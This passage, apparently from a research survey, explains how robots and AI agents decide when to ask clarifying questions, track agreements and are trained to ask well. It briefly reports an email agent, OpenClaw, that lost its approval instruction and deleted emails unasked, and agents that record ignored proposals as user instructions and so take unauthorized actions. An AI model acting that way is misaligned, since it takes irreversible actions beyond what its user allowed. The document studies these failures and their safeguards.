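The third step reverses a model that robots had used to understand people's commands, which is why the method is called inverse semantics. The score of a sentence is:

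score = fit with the intended action / sum of its fits with every possible action

As an invented example, suppose there are two white legs and "Give me the white leg" has a fit of 0.9 with each, so its score is 0.9 / 1.8 = 0.5. "Give me the white leg that is on the black table" might have a fit of 0.8 with the leg the robot needs and only 0.1 with the other. Its score is 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89, so the robot uses the longer sentence.

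In an online test, people saw a picture of the scene and a robot's request, then chose which of five videos showed the requested action.

| How the system chose its words | Example | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase | "Help me." | 21% |
| Template | "Please hand me part 2." | 47% |
| Best fit with the intended action | "Give me the white leg." | 52% |
| Best chance that the listener understands | "Give me the white leg that is on the black table." | 64% |
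| Written by the researchers | A request to pick up the leg lying on the table and hand it to the robot | 94% |

"Help me" worked about as well as random guessing, which would score 20%. The system did better when it considered the listener, but it still fell short of 94% because its model of a listener differed from real listeners. For instance, many people confused "near the black table" with "under the black table".

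Tellex and colleagues then had 16 people work on their own assembly task while the robots occasionally interrupted. Half the people heard "Please help me" and half heard specific requests. Responses to the specific requests were error-free 78% of the time, compared with 57% for "Please help me." People who heard specific requests also responded faster on average, and more of their attempts succeeded within a minute, but neither difference was statistically significant. Some people answered with clarifying questions, which the robots couldn't handle.

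### Getting help from passers-by

A robot may also need help from someone who has no stake in its task. CoBot, a robot that carries messages and objects around a university building, has no arms, so it can't press elevator buttons. It can wait by the elevator until someone comes, or go interrupt someone in an office. In *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso (2012) surveyed 50 people about which it should do.

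Most respondents thought that CoBot should first check whether somebody was already at the elevator, since that person would be pressing the buttons anyway. If CoBot had to fetch someone, 75% would have it ask whoever was closer. Most were willing to walk up to 15 meters to help. How recently CoBot had asked before, how often it had asked, and whether people were in a meeting all significantly affected whether they expected to help.

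People also disliked finding that they hadn't been needed. 69% would help again within eight hours if nobody else was at the elevator when they arrived, but only 47% would if someone else had turned up. These are predictions from a survey, and people may behave differently when a robot appears at their door.

Rosenthal and Veloso used the answers to write a planning rule. CoBot waits at the elevator for a limited time, then compares offices by distance, the chance that the person is in and willing to help, and the chance that the trip will be unnecessary. In Rosenthal, Biswas and Veloso's earlier *An effective personal mobile robot agent through symbiotic human-robot interaction* (2010), CoBot guided visitors around the building, and in return they helped it when it was unsure of its location.

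### Which questions people like a robot to ask

A robot learning a new skill has to find out which parts of a demonstration matter. If a person pours cereal from a certain height, the robot can't tell whether the height was important. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compares three types of question. A label question asks whether an attempt was right, a demonstration question asks the person to show something, and a feature question asks about one aspect of the task.

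In a first study of how people ask questions, twelve people learned four made-up tasks from videos and could question the experimenter. Each person asked roughly 41 questions, and 82% of the questions were feature questions. Most could be answered with "yes" or "no". In 62% of the questions, people used the objects in front of them, for example by holding up a green circle while asking whether the top layer had to be green.

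In the second experiment, 18 people taught skills to a robot called Simon, which asked scripted questions.

| Type | Example | Time to ask | Time to answer | People who found it smartest | People who found it easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Can I pour cereal like this?" (Simon pours) | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 3 | 10 |
| Demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 2 | 3 |
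| Feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 13 | 5 |

Only the difference in smartness was statistically significant. Simon also asked each type of question about a different skill, so part of any difference may come from the skill. The answer time for feature questions falls to 4.1 seconds without the few people who didn't understand the question at first.

Cakmak and Thomaz recommend that robots mainly ask feature questions, but these are the hardest for a robot to phrase in words people understand. Yes/no questions are easy to answer, but the answer can leave out an important condition. One participant told the robot, Simon, "yes" and then wrote in the survey that this was true only for a full box of cereal. Simon would have learned a rule that fails when the box is half empty.

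### Motion that reveals a goal

A robot can also show its goal without speaking. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguish predictable movement from legible movement. A movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can work it out quickly and confidently.

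Moving predictably can conflict with revealing the goal early. Suppose two bottles stand close together and the robot is reaching for the one on the right. Reaching straight for it is predictable, but for much of the way the hand could be heading for either bottle. Swinging the hand out to the right is less predictable but reveals the goal sooner.

To plan such movements, a robot needs to estimate what an observer would infer from a partial path. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give this formula:

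P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

Here S is the starting point, Q is where the hand is now, and P(G) is how likely goal G seemed beforehand. C is the cost of the path so far, such as its length, and V_G is the lowest cost of reaching G from a given point. A goal is probable if the path so far is an efficient start toward it.

For example, suppose a path's cost is its length, and both bottles are equally likely and 10 units from the start. After moving 4 units straight toward the right bottle, the hand is 6 units from it and 6.5 from the left one. The formula gives the right bottle a probability of 62%. If the hand instead moves 4 units along a line that veers to the right, it might be 6.2 units from the right bottle and 7.2 from the left one. The right bottle's probability is then 73%, even though the hand is slightly farther from that bottle.

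Dragan and Srinivasa compared legible and predictable movements in an online study with 432 people, who watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm. Some people rated how well a movement matched what they had expected. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. On a score that rewards quick, correct answers, legible movements averaged 6.75 and predictable ones 5.73. Random guessing would average 2.5. Predictable movements matched expectations better for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. Both effects were small.

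In a follow-up with five people, no two expected HERB to move the same way, which may explain why it was different. One thought its hand looked too big to fit between the objects, and another thought its arm looked stiff. To move as people expect, a robot needs information about what they think it can do.

In another experiment, with 297 usable responses, moderately exaggerating a robot's movement made its goal easier to guess, but exaggerating it further did not help. When Dragan and Srinivasa showed 90 people the first half of a movement, those who saw the most exaggerated version were more likely to think that neither object was the robot's goal. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) reports that the approach also improved performance, trust and comfort when people worked with a physical robot.

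### KnowNo: asking when more than one option survives

Whitney's robot relied on probabilities from a model its designers had tuned by hand. Robots that plan with a language model get their probabilities from that model, which may be badly overconfident. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, correct for this with conformal prediction, which uses past examples to set a threshold. Their system, KnowNo, takes four steps:

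1. A language model reads the instruction and a description of the scene, and writes four possible next actions. KnowNo adds a fifth, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right. The probability it gives each letter is that option's score.
3. KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches the threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks the person to choose.

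To set the threshold, developers collect N past examples and label the right option in each. For each example, they subtract the right option's score from 1, then sort the results from smallest to largest. If they can tolerate an error rate of ε, they take the result in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold is 1 minus that result.

Suppose the right options in nine examples had scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10. Subtracting each score from 1 and sorting the results gives 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90. For a success rate of 80%, ε is 0.2 and the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth result is 0.70, so the threshold is 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.

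Someone tells the robot to "place the bowl in the microwave", and the model scores the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35. Both scores reach the 0.30 threshold, so the robot asks which bowl to use. For another instruction, the scores are 0.75 and 0.15. Only one option reaches the threshold, so the robot acts. If the developers wanted 90% success instead, they would use the ninth result, which would lower the threshold to 0.10, and the robot would ask in both cases.

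Ren and colleagues used 400 examples, which took 1.5 to 4 hours to label. For tasks with several steps, they calibrated on the lowest score that any correct action received in the sequence.

KnowNo guarantees that, across new situations of the same kind as the examples, the options it keeps will include the right one at least as often as the developers specified. This holds even if the language model's probabilities are poor. GPT-3.5, for example, was biased toward the fourth and fifth options whatever they contained. KnowNo still reached its target with that model by asking for help more often, in 86% of cases compared with 67% for the stronger PaLM-2L.

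However, the guarantee doesn't cover several things that matter to a user:

- It can fail if the robot moves to a home unlike those in the examples.
- It concerns the average, so the robot could make most of its mistakes on one type of request.
- It counts melting a bowl and moving the wrong toy block as one mistake each, whereas a rule that weighs questions against harm would treat them very differently.
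- It assumes that the person always answers correctly.
- It doesn't include errors in seeing or handling objects. In a kitchen test with a target of 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed the task only 76% of the time.

KnowNo reduced requests for help by 10–24% compared with other methods. The main alternative added up the model's uncorrected probabilities until they reached a chosen level. With both methods tuned to plan equally well, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of kitchen tasks and the other method in 81%. KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of trials when a robot arm sorted toy food according to someone's preferences, but the tests were deliberately ambiguous, and without help the arm planned correctly only 41% of the time.

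Later work has improved on KnowNo. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) tested two other conformal methods in simulated object-finding tasks, and both were more accurate than KnowNo for any given number of questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) uses conformal prediction in a robot that can learn as well as act or ask.

### What recent studies with people add

KnowNo assumes that people answer correctly, which looks doubtful when a question is hard. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) make this criticism in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* and propose choosing questions partly by how easy they are to answer. They showed 1,200 people pictures of everyday objects, took the pictures away and asked which features were most memorable. When a robot has to find out which book someone wants, it asks about the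 feature that narrows down the candidates most, such as color. If two features are equally informative, it asks about the more memorable one.

In a test on 120 scenes, this method identified the right object 88.5% of the time, and people rated the questions easy to answer. The test covered only the first question in each conversation. The method uses memorability only to break ties, so the robot will still ask about an obscure feature if that feature is slightly more informative.

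Even a correct answer may not help the robot. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) describes robots that explore tunnel-like spaces while a person supervises from a distance. The robots learned from 134 past runs to estimate how much progress they would make alone and how much they would make after a person stepped in, and they ask when help is likely to make a difference. A simpler robot might send an alert whenever it has barely moved for 12 seconds.

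In a study with a physical robot, each participant supervised three missions with different alert rules. The learned rule produced more exploration per alert and less workload than fixed thresholds, and it helped novices more without making experts perform worse. So being stuck or unsure isn't enough reason for a robot to ask for help, because the person may not be able to help either.

People can also be slow to speak up. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025) observed 20 people who could ask for help while assembling a model with a robot. They took an average of 2.1 minutes to ask after realizing they needed help, and two never asked. Some stared at the robot in frustration, and some kept working and built something other than the assigned model. This counts against designing robots to treat a person's silence as a sign that all is well.

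### What carries over to software agents

An agent that writes reports could choose its questions as Tellex's robots chose their requests, by estimating how a listener without its context would interpret them. A user in sales may not understand "Should I use the closed ledger?", even if the question seems precise to an agent that has just read the finance database. The lesson from Jiang's tunnel robots also applies. If a query fails because of a fault that only the finance department can fix, asking the user about it wastes their time.

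KnowNo needs only a list of options and labelled examples, so a company with several hundred past requests could use it to decide when an agent should ask which quarter a user means. The guarantee would no longer hold if a new department with different habits started using the agent, or if the company changed its fiscal year.

Other findings depend on a scene that both parties can see. People understand "This one?" because the robot is pointing at something. They could judge the robot Simon's attempts at pouring in about three seconds because they had watched them, but checking a sales total takes longer.

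Legible motion has no exact equivalent in software. An agent could come close by first taking the step that most reveals its goal, such as creating a file called "Sales, April–June" before it runs any queries. A user who saw the name would know the agent's interpretation early enough to correct it. But the people in Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments were watching closely and knew that there were two possible goals, while a user who has asked an agent to write a report is probably doing something else.

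## Using the reply and keeping what was agreed

When the agent asks which quarter the user means and the user answers "fiscal", replying "Got it" doesn't show that the agent will change the report. *Grounding as a Collaborative Process* (Benotti and Blackburn, 2021) describes a person who asked the chatbot BlenderBot about Blender, then explained that they didn't mean the 3D software. BlenderBot replied "Oh, I see", but when the person added that they meant the chatbot, it said it liked to use it to make 3D models. Current models would rarely fail as plainly as BlenderBot, which dates from 2020, but an agent can make the same mistake less visibly by thanking the user and leaving half the report on the old months. Some models in Ambig-SWE also ignored the answers they got.

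To use the reply properly, the agent has to do five things:

1. Interpret the reply. "Fiscal" settles the months only if the agent also knows that the fiscal year starts in February.
2. Revise the plan. A report on May through July should compare sales with February through April, not with January through March.
3. Undo the work that rested on the old guess, including charts, slide titles and any sentence about growth. If a draft has already gone to a colleague, the agent can only send a correction.
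4. Show the change, for instance by writing "The report now covers May through July, compared with February through April. I've redone both charts."
5. Record the agreement, so that the user doesn't have to answer the same question in November.

It is easy to leave the third step incomplete. An agent that replaces the total but keeps the old comparison would report growth between two periods that aren't consecutive, and the figure would look normal. It helps if, when the agent makes a guess, it notes which parts of the work depend on it.

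### Unclear replies and changing goals

People's replies often leave out the fact the agent needed. If the agent asks about the quarter and about returned goods in one message, the user may answer "fiscal" and overlook the second question. A reply can also be wrong. If the user writes "fiscal, so April through June", the label and the months conflict, and the agent should point this out instead of choosing one. If the user asked on Monday for net sales but mentions "the gross figures" on Wednesday, the later message could be a slip, a change of mind or a request for a second table.

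Goals also change because the user has seen something new. After seeing a table by region, the user may realize that the board will ask whether the northern office was already declining last year. The agent's question can have the same effect.

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Oracle Communication*, tested agents under these conditions with the benchmark Drift-Bench++. They took existing tasks in which an agent finds a product in an online shop or handles customers' requests for a retailer or an airline. They wrote each goal as a set of conditions, such as a product's features and maximum price, and then produced a request that misrepresented the goal, for instance by dropping a condition or giving a wrong value. Two language models had to identify each alteration independently, and the researchers ran both versions of the task to check that the alteration affected the outcome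 as intended.

The simulated user differs from those in most benchmarks in two ways:

- Their patience is limited. Each question uses up some of it, and each proposal they reject uses up more. Once the agent can't afford another question, it has to act on what it knows.
- Their goal may change without a full announcement. This can happen when patience runs low or when the agent's question touches on a related subject, and the agent has to find out what the user now wants.

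The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by agents running DeepSeek-V4-Pro, first overall and then after a change of goal.

| Agent | Online shop | After a change | Retailer | After a change | Airline | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 53 | 46 | 50 | 33 | 47 | 29 |
| Simple method of asking | 55 | 49 | 68 | 56 | 55 | 41 |
| Tracks the user's intent in a ledger | 56 | 52 | 69 | 59 | 58 | 41 |
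| Ledger plus verification | 57 | 53 | 72 | 62 | 58 | 39 |
| Adapts from one task to the next | 58 | 53 | 71 | 61 | 59 | 37 |

Asking made a large difference for the retailer and a small one in the online shop. The researchers think this is because misunderstandings do more harm when an agent changes records than when it searches for a product. The more elaborate agents scored only a few points higher than those that asked simple questions. On the airline tasks, they did no better after the goal changed, though those results varied a lot between runs.

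The paper's claim that asking consistently helps is slightly too strong. One published method, Belief Graph, completed 46% of the shopping tasks, fewer than the agent that never asked. No method drew out more than about half of what the user had held back. The lower scores after a goal change also overstate the effect of the change, because changes tend to come when the user is already running out of patience. Agents also did worse when goals could change than when changes were switched off, which is better evidence of the effect.

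Zhang and colleagues also examined ten weeks of sessions with a commercial agent, 16,596 in all. Among the sessions on which two judges strictly agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user said and what they wanted. Those sessions used more tool calls and received lower scores, although difficult tasks could cause both the mismatch and the poor results.

### Repairing a misunderstanding after the agent has acted

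Users notice some misunderstandings only when they see the finished report. Benotti and Blackburn argue that making mistakes and recovering from them together is a normal part of establishing common ground, because much of what people take for granted becomes explicit only when communication starts to break down. They cite research on babies about one year old who ask for a doll, get it by accident and still repeat "doll!", apparently because they want the adult to understand them. The paper recommends judging dialogue systems by how many mistakes they can't recover from, as well as by their accuracy on a fixed set of examples.

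One party also can't withdraw something from common ground alone. Suppose the agent delivers a total of $5.2 million, and the user mentions it to a board member. The agent then notices that the total includes returned goods and replaces the file with one that has the correct figure, $4.8 million, but the user is still quoting the old number. The agent should instead tell the user that the earlier total included returns, give the new one and ask whether the user has passed the old one on, since the agent can't know who else has seen the old figure.

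Benotti and Blackburn's evidence is a few conversations with old systems. In one, a text adventure running on the 2019 model GPT-2 described a purse with seven gold coins and then counted eighty-one. When the player objected, the game moved on to an inn. Benotti and Blackburn's advice to focus on "error recovery, not error avoidance" works well for a draft report, but it would be a poor rule for an agent that deletes files, because discussing the mistake afterwards doesn't restore them.

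### Early guesses in long conversations

A model can also fail to recover when the user has supplied every correction and the whole conversation is still in its context. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) took complete instructions for six kinds of task, such as writing code and solving maths problems, and split each into pieces. In one problem, a man buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how much profit a friend made on a house, then gives the figures one message at a time.

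The study tested 15 models from 2025 or earlier, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, the models performed 39% worse when the instructions were split across messages than when they were given complete. When the models got all the pieces as a list in a single message, they reached 95% of their performance with the complete instructions, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

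Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times, so they could measure a model's ability separately from its reliability. A model's score in its better runs (the 90th percentile) fell by only 16%, but the gap between its better and worse runs more than doubled, to about 50 points out of 100. The models could often still solve the problem, but whether they did depended heavily on how the conversation went.

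The researchers trace this mostly to premature answers. A model attempts a full solution before it has the facts, fills the gaps with assumptions, and keeps relying on that attempt after the user supplies the facts. It also gives too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those between. After the first message in the sales example, the agent might draft a report on gross sales for April through June. The user then mentions the fiscal quarter, returns and regions in three separate messages, and the agent patches the draft each time. The final version could easily cover the right months but still include a column of gross sales.

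The simulated user was more rigid than a real one and never revealed more than one new piece of information per message. But the scoring favored the split conversations, because a model could try an answer after every message and got credit for its best one. Warning the models that information would arrive gradually improved results by only about 1%.

Laban's team later repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The Decoder reported in February 2026, in *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, that the drop had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and that some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python tasks. The strongest models of late 2026 came out after this test.

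Repeating all earlier requirements in every message improved results by 15–20%, but a complete instruction still worked better. Laban and colleagues advise users to have the model collect their requirements into one instruction and to start a new conversation with it. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, automate a similar step with a "mediator" that rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions, and report that this significantly reduces the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) concludes that training can largely close the gap.

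An agent could apply the same idea before producing a final version. It would write out the current brief, such as "Net sales for May through July, by region, for the board on Thursday", and build the report from that instead of patching the first draft again. It should also show the user the brief, in case a requirement is missing.

### An instruction lost in a summary

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to delete or archive and to wait for her approval before acting. According to Fortune (2026), this had worked for weeks on a test inbox, but in her real inbox the agent lost the instruction and started deleting emails.

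Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer it was running on. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which the agent plans to trash everything older than February 15 that isn't on its "keep list", while Yue asks what it is doing. Fortune reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

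Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a long task approaches the limit, the agent's software replaces the older text with a summary. Her real inbox was much larger than the test inbox, and the summary apparently left out the instruction to wait. This is her diagnosis of a single incident, but it is plausible because a summary can easily keep a task and omit a condition attached to it.

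If the agent never had to condense its context while working on the test inbox, weeks of good results there gave her little information about this risk. Enforcing the limit in software avoids the risk. For example, the email tool can block all deletions until the user has approved a list. A stop button should likewise halt the software directly, because a "stop" message works only if the model acts on it.

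### Remembering a proposal as an agreement

Many agents now keep a separate memory that lasts from one conversation to the next. This would let the sales agent look up the fiscal year in November, but it creates a new problem if the memory doesn't record who agreed to what. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that offers to decline all future sales pitches. In one version the user accepts, and in the other the user changes the subject. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first case and ask in the second.

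The researchers built 160 scenarios of this kind, each with five possible histories: the user accepts the assistant's proposal, ignores it, revises it, accepts it only for certain situations, or never receives it. Each proposal appears in a history of 18 conversations spread over several months.

An agent got a pair of histories right only if it acted when the user had accepted the proposal and asked when the user had ignored it, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero. The study used four inexpensive models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3.8-Flash. With the full conversations available, they got 3% to 14% of the pairs right. None of the four memory systems raised any model above 23%, although two of those systems scored 75% on ordinary tests of tracking users' preferences or updated facts.

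The agreement can get lost at several points. One memory system, LangMem, often failed to store the evidence of whether the user had agreed. Another, A-Mem, usually stored it but failed to retrieve it. Even when the model was given the full conversations, 71% of the errors occurred although the evidence was available to it. Storing more could also increase errors. Adding the text of the proposals to the Mem0 memory system made Qwen act on ignored proposals 53% of the time instead of 26%.

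Chen and colleagues also examined the memories of two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis. When these agents stored a proposal the user had ignored, they recorded it as a fact about the user or as confirmed information 86–100% of the time. An agent that later consults such a memory has no reason to ask the user, because its own suggestion now looks like the user's instruction.

The proposed remedy, called the Grounding Layer, keeps a ledger of arrangements and checks it before any action with real consequences. It can also consult the original conversation for anything the ledger missed. For the sales report, the ledger might look like this:

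| Arrangement | Proposed by | Status | Applies to | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Quarter" means fiscal quarter | User | Accepted | All sales reports | User's message of August 4 |
| Group sales by region | User | Accepted | Reports for the board | User's edit to the plan |
| Email the report to regional managers each quarter | Agent | No answer | Nothing yet | Agent's message of August 5 |

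With the full conversations available, the Grounding Layer raised the share of correct pairs from 6% to 56% for DeepSeek-Flash and from 13% to 49% for Qwen, but the agents still got about half the pairs wrong. With LangMem, the layer cut unauthorized actions from 30% to 9% and from 44% to 8%, respectively.

The scenarios are also clearer than much real conversation. In real chats, Chen and colleagues found that users accepted 41% of an assistant's proposals only implicitly and gave no sign of taking up another 24%. The agents they tested treated both the same way. But a user who moves on to the next subject may have understood a proposal without agreeing to it, so an agent should get an explicit yes to a standing arrangement, such as emailing the managers every quarter.

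### Agreements that go out of date

Even a correct record of what the user accepted can mislead an agent once the work has moved on. In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) studied this in three settings: a scientific team that had agents write analysis code, a machine-learning research team, and their own group at Microsoft Research.

The scientific team had its agent ask structured questions one at a time before any analysis began. Team members often answered them together, and once three people gave three different answers to the same question. The sessions gave the team a common understanding, but much of the discussion was missing from the agent's files, so colleagues who took over the work could see what the team had decided but often not why. Members of the machine-learning team believed they were pursuing the same objective but interpreted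 it differently, and often noticed only at the next meeting. Agents widened these differences because they produced more than any one person could follow.

Lindley and colleagues' group had stored its goals and plans in files for its agents, along with 186 meeting transcripts. The agents consulted the goal files first, but those files often stayed the same as people kept developing their ideas in meetings and while editing documents. The researchers describe a cycle in which a team builds a shared understanding and acts on it, then members' views diverge and the team has to rebuild it. They propose that systems help people and agents judge whether a stored goal is still current, whether something has replaced it and who accepts it.

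These are small qualitative studies, and in one of them the researchers studied themselves. Nobody has yet tested whether systems designed this way work better. Still, the cases make it doubtful that storing more context is enough. The paper also cites a study in which context files made agents more expensive to run but didn't generally make them more successful.

Rechecking every agreement before every step would exhaust the user. Lindley and colleagues suggest concentrating on "consequential moments", when an action depends on a record that may be out of date and a mistake would be hard to undo or would spread to other people's work. In November, the sales agent can reuse the fiscal calendar without asking, because companies seldom change it. But according to its notes, the board is still deciding whether to close the northern office, and the board may have voted in September. The agent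 should ask whether the decision is still open before building another report around it.

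## Training agents to ask well

Developers can build software around a language model to weigh possible questions or keep a record of agreements. They can also train the model itself to ask better questions. This takes deliberate effort because the usual training methods do little to encourage question-asking.

### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Developers commonly train chat models on people's preferences. Raters see a conversation with several possible next replies and choose the best one. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict these choices, then train the chat model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

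Suppose a rater compares two replies to the request for "the quarterly sales report." One is a finished report on April through June, and the other is the question "Fiscal or calendar quarter?" The rater doesn't know the company's calendar and never sees the report that would have followed the question, so the finished report looks more helpful.

Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* that this is why models seldom ask. One of their experiments gives the idea some support. They had a reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single replies, pick the best of several clarifying questions, then trained three models on its picks. The accuracy of the eventual answers rose by 2.4 points for Llama 2 but hardly changed for Gemma and Llama 3, which suggests that comparisons of single replies reveal little about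 which questions are useful.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who wants code that splits a text file into words. One reply adds steps nobody requested, such as deleting common words, and another asks about the user's preferences. An AI judge rated the first reply more helpful. Shaikh and colleagues also found that preference training partly explains why GPT-3.5 rarely asks questions. Both findings fit the explanation that raters favor answers over questions, but the first is a single example, and neither comes from human raters choosing between an answer and a useful question.

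Developers also train agents by having them attempt tasks and rewarding correct results. An agent that correctly guesses "fiscal" earns the same reward as one that asked. Over enough attempts, the agent that asks should still earn more reward because it succeeds more often. But rewarding any single success can reinforce a lucky guess or a question that made no difference to the result.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence of this problem in *CLEAT*. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with rewards for results alone. Its score on travel-planning tasks rose from 27% to 42%, but its accuracy at judging which requests lacked information barely changed, from 65.7% to 66.1%. In another test, which removes necessary facts from problems, the untrained model answered 38.7% of problems correctly but recovered all the missing facts in only 24.2%, so it answered at least 14.5%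 of the problems correctly without recovering all the missing facts. Some of those answers may have been sensible inferences, but a reward based only on correct answers would be the same for lucky guesses.

### Judging a question by what follows

An early remedy was to keep the questions that make a good answer more likely. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, started with 550 everyday requests, such as which wine goes with steak, and descriptions of 110 invented people. GPT-4 saw each description and wrote the ideal response for that person. The training then repeated three steps:

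1. The model being trained, Mistral-7B, held ten short conversations about each request with another language model, which played the person.
2. The researchers calculated how likely the original Mistral-7B would be to write the ideal response after each conversation. They kept the conversation that made it most likely.
3. They trained the model on the questions from that conversation and on its own answer to the request.

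If the ideal sales report covers May through July, a question about the quarter makes that report much more likely, while a question about the font barely changes its likelihood.

After two rounds of training, GPT-4 preferred the trained model's responses to the original model's in 72% of comparisons. When trained on questions without answers, the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking. Training on GPT-4's ideal responses instead of the model's own led it to invent facts about users, because those responses contained details that no question had brought out. The length of each conversation was also fixed, at up to three exchanges, so the model learned what to ask but not when to stop asking.

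Zhang and colleagues trained a model to decide when to ask by comparing clarifying questions with direct answers. They used factual questions to which different people had given different answers, and treated each answer as the one a particular user expected. For each one, the model proposed six clarifying questions and one direct answer. Simulated users replied to the clarifying questions, and the model then answered each user. The researchers trained the model to prefer the option that gave the most users the answer they expected, with ties going to the direct answer. For example, if half the users asking for a sales report mean fiscal quarters and half mean calendar quarters, a good question is better because it lets the model satisfy all of them instead of half.

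A version that always asked one question scored 4.4 to 5.6 points higher out of 100 than one trained with the reward model. A version that could choose whether to ask did so about 56–61% of the time and scored roughly 3 to 4 points higher than a model that never asked. However, it was hardly better than chance at identifying ambiguity. With Llama 2, its choices matched people's labels 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for random choices.

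Clarifying questions also improved answers to requests that people considered unambiguous. The simulated user knew the expected answer when it replied, so its replies may have hinted at it, even though the researchers excluded any that contained the answer itself.

CollabLLM looks further ahead. For each possible reply, a language model plays the user through the next few exchanges, and the reply earns a reward for the whole resulting conversation:

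reward = task success − penalty for length + interactivity score

The penalty grows with the amount of text, up to 1, and another language model scores interactivity from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way and compared it with the same model only instructed to ask questions. The trained model solved more math problems (16.5% versus 12.5%) and more coding problems (13% versus 11%) while writing less text.

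In the CollabLLM study, 201 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with CollabLLM, the untrained model or the model instructed to ask questions. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6%. Its users spent 10.4% less time than those with the untrained model and 15.6% less than those with the instructed model, which tended to ask unnecessary questions. Even so, one CollabLLM user complained of having to repeat information. The study measured time rather than the number of questions, and it required at least eight exchanges, so it doesn't show how people would react to questions during a quick task.

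### Rewarding questions for what they find out

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) published a method for software tasks in April. They first removed different kinds of information from bug reports and estimated how much each kind affected whether a coding agent could fix the bug. Error messages seemed to matter most and descriptions of the expected behavior much less, although the estimates were too uncertain to rank them reliably.

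CLARITI is an 8-billion-parameter model trained to write questions before the coding agent starts work. Its reward has four parts, and a set of questions that fails an early part gets no reward.

| CLARITI rewards questions that | What this discourages |
|---|---|
| The bug report doesn't already answer | Asking for the exit code when the report states it |
| Fit this particular bug | Asking everyone the same stock questions |
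| The user can answer | Asking in what order hidden parts of the program run |
| Seek information that strongly affects success | Spending questions on less useful details |

An agent tried to fix bugs from 250 incomplete reports, with a simulated user to answer questions. It fixed 22.4% of the bugs without asking anything, 36.8% when CLARITI asked the questions, and 35.6% when GPT-5 wrote them. With complete reports, it fixed 41.6%. CLARITI asked an average of 3.0 questions, compared with 5.1 for GPT-5. This is more convincing than the difference in success rates, which amounts to three bugs.

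Without the reward for answerable questions, success fell to 24.4%. It isn't clear why the drop was so large, since the share of questions the user could answer fell only from 37% to 34%. Even with the reward, most of CLARITI's questions failed to draw out missing information.

In June, *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* described a separate small model, the clarifier, that watches an agent serve a retailer's customers and can ask a question after the agent uses a tool. It earns a reward for making the customer's true goal more likely:

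reward = [log P(goal | conversation, question, reply) − log P(goal | conversation)] / L

P is the probability the clarifier assigns to a written description of the goal, and L is the description's length. In an invented example, a reply that raises the average log probability per word from −0.9 to −0.6 gives a reward of 0.3. Asking nothing gives a reward of 0, and an irrelevant question can give a negative reward because it adds distracting text.

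Across five agents, the clarifier raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and asked 1.2 questions per task. A larger untrained model in the same role asked 2.6 questions and achieved 23.0%. The gain is modest, and missing information wasn't the main obstacle for every agent. One agent succeeded on only 18% of tasks even when it was given the full goal at the start.

Like any measure of information gain, this reward can favor details that don't affect the result. It also requires a complete written goal, which the developers have during training but a real user seldom provides.

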